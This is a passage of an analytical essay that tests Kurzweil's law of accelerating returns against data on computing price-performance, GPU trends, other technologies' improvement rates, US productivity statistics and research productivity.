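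Comparing the level with the formula is harder because it depends on what counts as a calculation. A chip can do more calculations per second if it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. By this measure, the average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by 8 gives the approximate number of 8-bit calculations per second, which are common in AI. Older scientific computing typically used 32 or 64 bits.

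| Chips and precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula's 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average chip, 32-bit | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 1,150 times |
| Average chip, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 570 times |
| Average chip, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 290 times |
| Average chip, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 140 times |
| Best chip, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 110 times |
| Best chip, 8-bit, in 2005 dollars | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | 70 times |

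The fairest comparison is probably with the best chip at 8-bit precision, since the formula is meant to describe the frontier of computing. That chip, Google's TPU v6e, falls short of the formula's prediction by about two orders of magnitude. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 narrows the gap, but not enough to change the conclusion.

Other choices would widen it. Google doesn't sell the TPU v6e, so its price in these figures is roughly what Google pays to have it made, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin. The prices also leave out the rest of the computer, whereas another Epoch AI estimate includes the cost of the server around the chips. Dividing by the number of bits is also approximate, because some of the newest chips are built to be especially fast at 4-bit calculations.

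Because Kurzweil's forecast doubles every year, a hundredfold shortfall put the best chips only about seven years behind schedule at the end of 2025. His formula passes the TPU v6e's figure in late 2018. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2033, ten years later than he expected.

The error is easier to judge next to the errors of simpler forecasts. All three forecasts below start from the formula's figure for 2000. The last uses Nordhaus's estimate that computing per dollar grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001.

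| Forecast from 2000 | Calculations per second per $1,000 in 2025 | Compared with the best chip at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 110 times too high |
| Constant doubling time of 1.2 years | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 10 times too high |
| Constant growth of 55% a year | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3 times too low |

The 55% forecast is the closest, and it is also near the average chip's 1.8 × 10¹⁴. Someone who in 2001 had ignored the apparent acceleration and extended the average rate since 1940 would have made a much better forecast than Kurzweil did.

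The shortfall from Kurzweil's curve built up over twenty years. During that time the frontier moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for AI, the kind of succession he expected to keep the growth rate rising. His supporters can reasonably argue that a few years of slower growth may show only one approach flattening before the next takes over, since long-run growth has been uneven before, but that explanation fits a twenty-year shortfall less well. A future technology could still bring computing back to his curve, but performance per dollar would have to double faster than every 0.9 years for a long time.

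### Has computing sped up or slowed down since 2000?

Kurzweil's more recent data support the same conclusion. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) plots the best computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023 and describes the result as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth and no longer a double exponential.

Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That works out to one doubling every 16 months, the same pace he gives for today. In 2005 he put the doubling time at 12 months, and his formula implied an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023. Letters from Prometheus points out that Kurzweil's own data for 2023 are about two orders of magnitude below his forecast.

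The new chart shows a hint of acceleration. Kurzweil told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the end of the series. Combined with the rise since 2005, those figures imply that calculations per dollar doubled about every 19 or 20 months before 2005 and every 16 months afterwards. But if the final figure in the series counts 8-bit calculations and the 2005 figure counts 32-bit ones, adjusting for precision would remove the difference in doubling times.

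The table below compares doubling times from several sources with those the formula gives for the middle of each period. The first four rows come from AI Impacts, which drew on Nordhaus and other researchers.

| Period | Measure, per dollar | Measured doubling time (years) | Formula's doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | Standard operations | More than 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1980–2001 | Standard operations | 1.2 | 1.4 |
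| 2000–2014 | Instructions | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2011–2017 | 32-bit calculations | 3.0 to 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 2005–2023 | Kurzweil's best machines | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | Bit-operations, AI chips | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Computing clearly sped up around 1980, and for the next twenty years it improved even faster than the formula implies, so a curve fitted in 2001 bent convincingly upwards. Kurzweil's claim required growth to speed up, but none of the later measures shows a doubling time shorter than the 1.2 years of the 1980s and 1990s. The measures differ too much to say exactly how far growth slowed.

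Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, have improved more slowly in speed per dollar than in speed alone. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. Speed in 16-bit calculations doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices also rose by about 15% a year. Speed per dollar therefore grew by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years. For 32-bit calculations, it doubled about every two and a half years. Adjusting for inflation would shorten both doubling times by a month or two. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found similar doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

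Part of the progress in GPU speed comes from calculating with shorter numbers. NVIDIA's chips moved from 32-bit to 16-bit calculations in 2016, and the newest ones can use 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. They find that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The gains from shortening numbers must also end, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

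Other parts of the computer have improved much more slowly. In the same GPUs, memory bandwidth per dollar, or how fast a chip can fetch data relative to its price, grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data gains little from faster arithmetic.

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber, collects other examples. The capacity of the main type of memory chip doubled every 18 months for twenty years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, although Kurzweil's 2005 book had projected the trend to 2016. Hard-drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011, then stayed fairly flat.

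Kurzweil can fairly answer that clock speed doesn't matter if manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and that people care about computing per dollar. But that answer doesn't apply to memory, which programs also need and whose capacity he expected to grow exponentially.

### How fast other technologies improve

Computing is an unusual technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields covering 97% of the total. Only about 30 technologies had measured improvement rates, so they estimated the rest from how central each field's patents are in the network of citations between patents. The idea is that a technology improves faster if it draws on advances in many others. Their equation is

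K = e^(6.22X − 4.97) · e^(σ²/2)

K is the yearly improvement rate, X is the average centrality of the field's patents on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second factor is a statistical correction. Before the correction, K is about 15% a year when X is 0.5 and about 54% when X is 0.7.

| Field | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Managing computer networks | 228.8% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
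| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |
| Candles | 2.8% |

More than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, so their performance takes more than five years to double. Only 201 fields, or 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for integrated chips, and over half of those are in computing and communications. The highest figures are the least reliable, because researchers have rarely measured software performance directly and there is no obvious unit for the quality of network management.

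These estimates assume a constant rate for each field, so they can't show whether any field is speeding up. They show that Kurzweil's main examples come from the fast end of a very wide range. A few other technologies have measurements from several periods.

One of Kurzweil's favourite examples is the cost of sequencing a human genome, which he writes has fallen by about 99.997% since his 2005 book, or 15 halvings in under twenty years. Most of that fall came in one burst. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, halving every 1.6 years. New machines then cut it to under $8,000 by late 2011, halving it every five months. The cost then took more than ten years to fall to about $500, halving every 2.7 years. An average over the whole period would suggest rapid exponential improvement and hide both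 the acceleration and the slowdown.

The price of solar panels fell faster in the 2010s than in earlier decades. In 2019 dollars, panels cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, $5 in 2000, $2 in 2010 and 40 cents in 2020. The price halved about every five and a half years until 2000, every seven or eight years in the 2000s, when the purified silicon used to make panels was scarce, and about every four years in the 2010s. Gains in efficiency, however, have slowed. The best silicon cells converted 6% of sunlight into electricity in 1954 and about 25% by 1999, but have gained only two or three percentage points since. The theoretical limit is around 29%, so efficiency is near the top of an S-curve, while cost is still falling quickly.

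Lithium-ion batteries have improved more steadily. Their price per kilowatt-hour of capacity fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, halving roughly every five years. That is close to the 13.3% annual improvement that Singh and colleagues estimate from patents for batteries and fuel cells.

Growing production may explain much of the progress in both technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2012) tested six rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, using data up to past dates to forecast later costs. The best was Wright's law, under which each doubling of the total number ever produced cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. A rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well, because production itself tends to grow exponentially. Under Wright's law, costs fall faster when production grows faster,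 as happened with solar panels. The decline in costs keeps accelerating only while the growth rate of production keeps rising, which it can't do once most people who want the product have it.

Airliner speed is a clear case of a technology that stalled. The Douglas DC-3 cruised at about 330 km/h in 1936, the first jet airliner at about 740 km/h in 1952, and Concorde at about 2,150 km/h in 1976. The record doubled roughly every 15 years for forty years and hasn't changed in the fifty years since. Actual speeds have fallen since Concorde retired, which a chart of records doesn't show. Fuel efficiency improved, but slowly. New airliners burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in 1968, an improvement of a little over 1% a year.

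Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The trend levelled off and recovered slightly after 2010. It measures the cost of finding drugs, not how good they are, so it is compatible with the 7.1% yearly improvement estimated for pharmaceuticals. Stricter safety rules and the difficulty of improving on existing medicines raise the cost.

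Between 2001 and 2022 the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 100,000-fold, but the number of new drugs per research dollar changed very little. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's expectation that medicine will speed up as it becomes an information technology. Cheaper information helps only with the steps that were held up by a lack of it, and a clinical trial still takes years to show whether a drug works.

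| Technology and measure | How the pace changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled every two years before and after 2000 | Steady |
| Computing per dollar | Faster after 1980, no faster since 2000 | Sped up, then slowed or held steady |
| Memory chip capacity | Doubling time rose from 18 months to four years by 2010 | Slowed |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | Halved every 1.6 years, then every five months, then every 2.7 years | Sped up, then slowed |
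| Price of solar panels | Halved every five and a half years before 2000, every four in the 2010s | Sped up |
| Price of lithium-ion batteries | Halved about every five years | Roughly steady |
| Airliner speed | Doubled every 15 years until 1976, no new record since | Stalled |
| New drugs per research dollar | Halved every nine years until about 2010 | Declined, then recovered slightly |

Only solar panels were still improving at an accelerating rate in the most recent period measured, and their doubling time shrank by about a quarter. These eight measures aren't a random sample of technology, but they include several of the cases most favourable to Kurzweil.

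Technology as a whole could still accelerate without any single technology doing so. Suppose computing improves by 40% a year and everything else by 5%. If computing grows from a tenth of all technology to half, the average improvement rises from 8.5% a year to 22.5%. But economists usually weight technologies by what people pay for them, so computing's share, and with it the average, can also fall, because people may spend less of their income on things that become very cheap.

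## Reading the pace from productivity statistics

Performance curves for single technologies can't be added together, because calculations per second and kilometres per hour have no common unit. Economists get round this by valuing everything an economy produces at the price people pay for it. They compare the total with the labour and equipment used to produce it, and treat growth in that ratio as a proxy for technological progress. This gives a single number for most of the economy, though it also reflects a good deal besides technology.

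### How economists calculate total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but it also rises when a firm simply buys more of the machines it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by dividing output by labour and capital combined. In the simplest version,

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and A is TFP. Nobody can observe A directly, so statisticians work out its growth as a residual, meaning whatever the growth of inputs fails to explain:

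growth of A = growth of Y − α · (growth of K) − (1 − α) · (growth of L)

The official American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and cover private business outside farming. In 2025 output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. Capital has a weight of a little under 40%, so combined inputs grew by 1.7%. The residual was 0.8% rather than 0.9% because of rounding. The labour figure adjusts for workers' age, sex and education, so a better-educated workforce counts as more labour, not better technology.

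The residual also includes economies of scale, better management and the movement of workers from weak firms to strong ones. In the short run it mostly follows the business cycle. American TFP fell by almost 6% between 1979 and 1982 without any loss of technical knowledge, because factories stood partly idle and idle machines still count as capital. Comparisons over a decade or more are therefore much more reliable than comparisons over a year or two.

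TFP leaves out some kinds of progress. The series excludes government, non-profit organisations and households. A free map on a phone adds only its advertising to measured output, and a drug that gives people ten more years of life adds only its sales. TFP also records gains in computing in the industry that makes the computers. When a bank buys faster computers, the statistics record more capital at the bank, and if the computers were made in Taiwan, the TFP gain does not appear in the American figures.

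### Seventy-five years of TFP

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives an index of TFP for every year since 1948, with 2017 set at 100. The index rose from 51.5 in 1950 to 108.4 in 2025, so the same amount of labour and capital produced a little over twice as much in 2025 as in 1950. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the gain had doubled every decade from its 1950s level, as Kurzweil's law requires.

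| Decade | Growth per year | Index points gained | Points gained if the decade starts and ends a year earlier | Points gained if the pace doubled every decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.3% | 7.2 | 10.0 | 7 |
| 1960–70 | 1.8% | 11.3 | 12.0 | 14 |
| 1970–80 | 0.9% | 6.5 | 7.8 | 29 |
| 1980–90 | 0.4% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 58 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 7.7 | 6.8 | 115 |
| 2000–10 | 1.1% | 9.8 | 8.4 | 231 |
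| 2010–20 | 0.4% | 4.4 | 7.3 | 462 |
| 2020–25 | 1.3% | 7.0 in five years | 6.5 in six years | 924 in the full decade |

Total factor productivity gained about 60% as many index points in the 2010s as in the 1950s, and its percentage growth rate was a third as high. If the gains had doubled every decade, the 2010s gain would have been 64 times the 1950s gain, and the index would have reached about 970 in 2020 instead of 101.

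The choice of end years affects the growth figures, because TFP jumped by 6% in the boom of 1950 and dipped in the pandemic year of 2020. Starting and ending each decade a year earlier raises growth in both the 1950s and the 2010s, but only moves the ratio between them from 0.6 to 0.7. No choice of years brings the ratio to 2, let alone 64.

Labour productivity figures are more favourable to Kurzweil's law. The Bureau reports them by business cycle, which removes most of the end-year problem. The last column of this table shows output per hour, with 1947 set at 100.

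| Period | TFP growth per year | Labour productivity growth per year | Average yearly gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 1.9% (from 1948) | 2.8% | 4.0 |
| 1973–90 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 3.2 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% | 6.3 |
| 2000–07 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 9.5 |
| 2007–19 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 6.3 |
| 2019–25 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 10.8 |

Labour productivity has accelerated when measured in absolute gains. Output per hour rose about one and a half times as much per year between 2007 and 2019 as between 1947 and 1973. At that pace, the annual gain doubles about every 80 years. Some of the gain comes from giving workers more equipment, which is why the TFP column looks weaker.

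### Is the trend a straight line?

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP grows by roughly constant amounts, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. Those who make the usual assumption have to explain why the percentage keeps falling. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year, so its growth rate, nearly 2.5% a year at first, had halved after forty years.

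The main test is forecasting. Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to productivity from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. Both fit the early years about equally well, but the exponential ended far too high while the straight line stayed close to the actual figures. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) updates the test by letting the trend in each model drift over time and scoring both on their ten-year forecasts since 1900. The additive (straight-line) model starts with a probability of only 10%, which barely changes with data up to 1960 but is close to 100% by 2022. In a sample of 23 countries, Philippon found that the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

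The Bureau's series supports this only in part. It gained an average of 0.73 points a year from 1950 to 1987 and 0.79 from 1987 to 2025, which is nearly the same. But it gained 1.08 points a year before 1973 and 0.62 after, a clear slowdown even in absolute terms. Splitting the series at 1973 is somewhat unfair because that year was a peak. Philippon also notes that series which adjust for workers' education, as the Bureau's does, show some slowing because part of the gain is credited to labour instead of TFP.

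What counts as "constant" also depends on how economists write the equation. Some define technology as multiplying labour alone, which amounts to raising A to the power 1/(1 − α). If α is 0.3, a straight line in A then becomes a gently accelerating curve. Jones and colleagues accept that they can't rule out mild curvature of this kind, but they reject the strong curvature of an exponential, which is the minimum Kurzweil's law requires.

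When TFP grows additively, output per hour and living standards still rise by a little more each year, as in the table above, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. But their percentage growth rate drifts towards zero.

Philippon does find acceleration further back, in rare jumps. American TFP has had one break since 1890, around 1930, after electricity had become widespread in factories and homes. In the estimates of Jones and colleagues, the yearly addition to TFP roughly tripled between the 1920s and 1950, then stayed near its new level. British income per person has two earlier breaks, one between 1650 and 1700 and one around 1830. On this reading, the pace has stepped up three times in about 350 years, far less often than every decade. The model can't predict the next step or whether AI will bring one.

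Kurzweil assumed in his equations that each addition to knowledge makes the next one proportionally easier. Jones and colleagues conclude that this feedback is close to zero for the economy as a whole.

### Gordon's special century

Gordon explains the same record by what people invented. He argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because its great inventions arrived together and changed nearly everything people did, and many of those changes could happen only once. His 2012 paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* gives as examples the move to cities, faster transport, year-round indoor temperature control and the end of carrying water into the home. In his account, productivity growth fell once those gains and their spin-offs were exhausted, and computers and the internet revived it only briefly, between 1996 and 2004.

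His dates fit the TFP series well. Growth averaged 1.7% a year from 1950 to 1972, 0.4% from 1972 to 1996, 1.6% from 1996 to 2004 and 0.6% from 2004 to 2019. Gordon (2014) calculates in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* that labour productivity grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in the eight decades before 1972 than in the four decades after.

The claim that some gains can happen only once is the weak part of the argument, because that is true of every invention. People can replace horses with cars only once, and letters with email only once. The claim matters only if new one-time gains have become smaller or rarer, and the evidence for that is the productivity record itself, so the claim doesn't independently explain the slowdown.

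Gordon's forecast of slow growth is based mostly on four headwinds other than technology, although it is often quoted as a forecast about technology. The headwinds are an ageing population that works fewer hours, stalled progress in education, rising inequality and government debt. (The 2012 paper had six.) In VoxEU's *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth*, he points out that the share of people in the labour force rose by 0.4% a year between 1972 and 1996, then fell by 0.5% a year between 2004 and 2014. The fall reduces income per person even if technology advances at the same speed. He says explicitly that his forecast does not depend on a future slowdown in innovation.

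Gordon predicted that labour productivity in the whole economy would grow 1.3% a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. The Bureau's figures for private business show average growth of about 1.7% a year from 2007 to 2025. Productivity usually grows a little more slowly in the whole economy than in private business, so his forecast looks somewhat too pessimistic so far, though much closer than any forecast of a boom.

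### Is the progress there but uncounted?

Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity slowed, but not that progress did. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, quotes his explanation from his 2024 book. He writes that the IBM computer he used as a student added $3.1 million to economic activity when his university bought it in 1963, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds a few hundred dollars.

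Prices miss a great deal of value, but computers are a poor example because American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s. A machine that is twice as fast for the same price therefore counts as more output. Kurzweil has a stronger case with free services. He values the time Americans spend on social media at the minimum wage and estimates a benefit of more than $1 trillion a year by 2019, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue in the official figures.

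If that estimate is right, the missing benefit equals roughly 5% of American output in 2019, which was about $21 trillion. If all of it appeared between 2004 and 2019, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, whereas TFP growth slowed by a full point. The estimate is also generous, because much of the time people now spend on social media used to go to television, which was also free to watch and missing from the figures.

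The economist Chad Syverson made this comparison more carefully in 2017, calculating that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion of output a year by 2015. The largest published estimate of the uncounted benefits of digital technology was less than a third of that, and most were far smaller. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no worse where people used or produced more digital technology. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, the slowdown should have been worse in those countries.

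David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 using a different method. They corrected the prices of computers, software and communications equipment for quality improvements that official figures had missed. The corrections raised growth in every period, but more in 1995–2004, when America still made much of its own hardware, so the slowdown afterwards became slightly larger. They treated free digital services as a gain in people's leisure rather than in business output, and judged that gain too small to make up for the slowdown.

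Both results reflect the fact that measurement error can explain an apparent slowdown only if the error has grown. Statisticians also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics, refrigerators and air conditioning when those were new. A ten-year doubling would require a much larger error, with true TFP in 2020 almost ten times the official figure.

### Is the payoff just late?

Another reply is that the benefits are real but slow to arrive. Factories began buying electric motors in the late 19th century, but most first used them to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had driven. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use, but only after reorganising their work around it.

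Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson worked out how this affects the statistics and called the result the productivity J-curve. If a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day and ten of them move to redesigning how the firm works, output falls to 90. The redesign is a valuable asset, but it doesn't count as output, so measured productivity drops by 10%. When the ten return, the new methods let all 100 workers make 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by 22%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started. Official figures therefore understate progress while firms are investing in a new technology and overstate it later.

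"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting the hidden investment tied to computers and software would make American total factor productivity about 16% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017. If all of that correction belongs to the years since 1950, it would raise the total gain over the period by about a third.

A delay between invention and productivity gains does little to support Kurzweil's law, because a constant delay shifts a curve without changing its shape. If technology doubled its pace every decade and productivity followed twenty years behind, productivity gains in the 1970s would reflect the inventions of the 1950s, and gains in the 2010s would reflect those of the 1990s. The gains would still double every decade. Only a lengthening delay could hide the acceleration. Without a date by which the gains should appear, people could also use the delay to excuse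 any disappointing figure. Computers had been in commercial use for more than forty years by 1996, so the revival that Gordon describes may have been the delayed gains from computing.

### Why fast computing can leave the total unchanged

Even perfect statistics would show slow growth if the fast-improving part of the economy were small. To a good approximation, an industry contributes its own rate of improvement multiplied by its share of spending. With computing and everything else as the two sectors,

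g = s · g₁ + (1 − s) · g₂

where g is total productivity growth, s is computing's share of spending, g₁ is the rate of improvement in computing and g₂ the rate elsewhere.

Suppose computing improves by 40% a year and accounts for 4% of spending, while the rest of the economy improves by 1.8%. Computing contributes 1.6 percentage points and the rest about 1.7, for a total of 3.3%. If computing speeds up to 60% a year, its contribution rises to 2.4 points. But if improvement elsewhere slips to 1%, the total barely changes. A large acceleration in one sector can be offset by a modest slowdown in the others, so both sides of the stagnation debate can point to real evidence.

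Overall growth then depends on whether computing's share of the economy grows. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), showed in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that this depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. If the elasticity is one, a 10% fall in price leads to about 10% more purchases, and spending stays the same. If it is above one, computing takes a growing share of the economy and raises overall growth. If it is below one, computing becomes so cheap that it has little effect on overall growth.

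The effect is very strong. In the table below, computing starts with 4% of spending and improves by 40% a year, everything else improves by 1%, and prices fall in line with productivity. Total growth begins at 2.6% in every row.

| Elasticity of demand for computing | Computing's share after 20 years | Total growth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
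| 1.1 | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 21% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the economy reaches something like Kurzweil's future within a generation, and with 0.5 it moves most of the way to stagnation. Growth stays near its old rate only if the elasticity is close to one, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one, since computing's share of investment had risen but the part of the economy that depended mainly on it was still small. TFP growth then fell, so the elasticity has probably not been well above one since. According to the Bureau, information-processing equipment accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in business capital in 2024.

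Quiggin also suggested why the elasticity might stay near one. In weather forecasting, computing power has to grow exponentially for forecasts to improve steadily. If most uses of computers are like that, each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of value, so exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in the economy. That would reconcile Moore's law with Philippon's result. But the elasticity depends on how many kinds of work computers can do, and it would rise if machines took over jobs that only people could do before.

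### The revival since 2019

American total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019. It rose by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. In index points, it has gained 1.08 a year since 2019, about the same as in the 1960s and roughly double the pace of the previous fifteen years.

Labour productivity figures are available for more recent months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1% growth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, using the figures first published on 5 November. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 3.6% for the quarter alone. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised these figures to 2.4% for the year and 4.9% for the quarter. Mutikani (2026),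 in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, traces the change to a large upward revision of economic output. TFP figures are also revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs* (2025) first put TFP growth in 2024 at 1.3%.

Some economists already see a lasting change. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, estimates the trend in labour productivity at 2.5% a year, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005. He used a statistical filter that separates a smooth trend from short-term swings. Such filters are least reliable at the end of a series, because there are no later data to show whether a rise lasted. Fleming also mentions that official figures may miscount the hours of unauthorised immigrants, and that few firms outside the technology sector had built AI deeply into their work by 2025.

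So far the revival has only returned labour productivity growth to about its long-run average, at 2.3% a year since the end of 2019 against 2.2% since 1947. TFP growth of 1.0% is well below the 1.6% of 1996–2004. The improvement does not extend to manufacturing, where output per hour has risen by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Single years are almost useless as evidence of how fast technology is changing. The three largest yearly rises in TFP since 1990 came in 1992, 2010 and 2021, all during recoveries from recession, and TFP fell the year after each.

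A rough calculation shows how long one has to wait. Yearly TFP growth since 1990 has typically strayed about one percentage point from its average. If each year is an independent draw, the average over n years has a typical error of 1/√n points. For a change in trend of d points to be twice as large as that error,

n = (2/d)²

A rise of one point would stand out after four years, a rise of half a point after 16, and the 0.4-point rise since 2019 only after 25. The revival of the 1990s raised TFP growth by more than a point, so a few years of data were enough to detect it, but it ended within eight years. Jones and colleagues estimate that telling additive from exponential growth takes ten to twelve years of new data. If the improvement since 2019 stays at its present size, it won't be detectable in the statistics until the 2040s. A change on the scale Kurzweil expects would show up within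 a year or two.

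## Setting discoveries against the effort spent on them

Productivity statistics and performance curves measure what research produces but not how much work it takes. Suppose two technologies each improve by 35% a year for forty years. One has 1,000 researchers throughout, while the other starts with 1,000 and ends with 18,000. Their performance curves are identical, but the second technology's progress depends on a workforce that can't grow at that rate forever.

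The difference matters for Kurzweil's law because his equations include both a growing stock of knowledge and growing spending. Comparing progress with effort helps show how much each contributed.

### Dividing growth by effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set out what is now the standard method. The final version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), has the same headline result. They define

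research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in a technology or an economy. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by what a highly educated worker earns. If a company spends $10 million on research and such a worker earns $50,000, the company has 200 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment.

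Dividing research spending by wages instead of prices avoids counting higher pay as extra effort. Wages rise faster than prices as a country gets richer, so a laboratory with the same staff costs more each decade even after inflation.

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage growth rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Kurzweil's equations have this property because they make the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending.

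Moore's law gives the clearest test. Bloom and colleagues treat transistors per chip as growing a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. They estimate from the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014 instead of every two years.

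The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. It is eightfold if each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on the broadest definition. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since in 1971 it was young and did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

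Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation in other fields:

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3 times | Fell 12-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3 times | Fell 5.8-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.0 times | Fell 3.8-fold |
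| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times | Rose by about two-thirds |
| Years of life saved from cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 times | Fell 4.8-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 times | Fell 25-fold |
| Sales of listed companies | Three decades | 3.8 times | Fell 9.2-fold |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | Fell 41-fold |

The crop figures include research on pesticides and other crop protection. Counting only research on better seeds makes the falls larger (52-fold for corn) and turns cotton's rise into a fall.

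In the medical figures, the number of published clinical trials is the measure of effort. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But the years saved per trial had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder. Publications are also a doubtful measure of effort. If doctors write more papers about the same amount of work, research productivity appears to fall. Counting all cancer publications instead of only trials reduces the fall from 4.8-fold to 1.2-fold.

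The company figures may also exaggerate the fall in research productivity, because companies often list on the stock market while they are growing quickly and slow down as they mature, regardless of the supply of ideas. Still, research productivity rose at only about 12% of the companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow for three decades.

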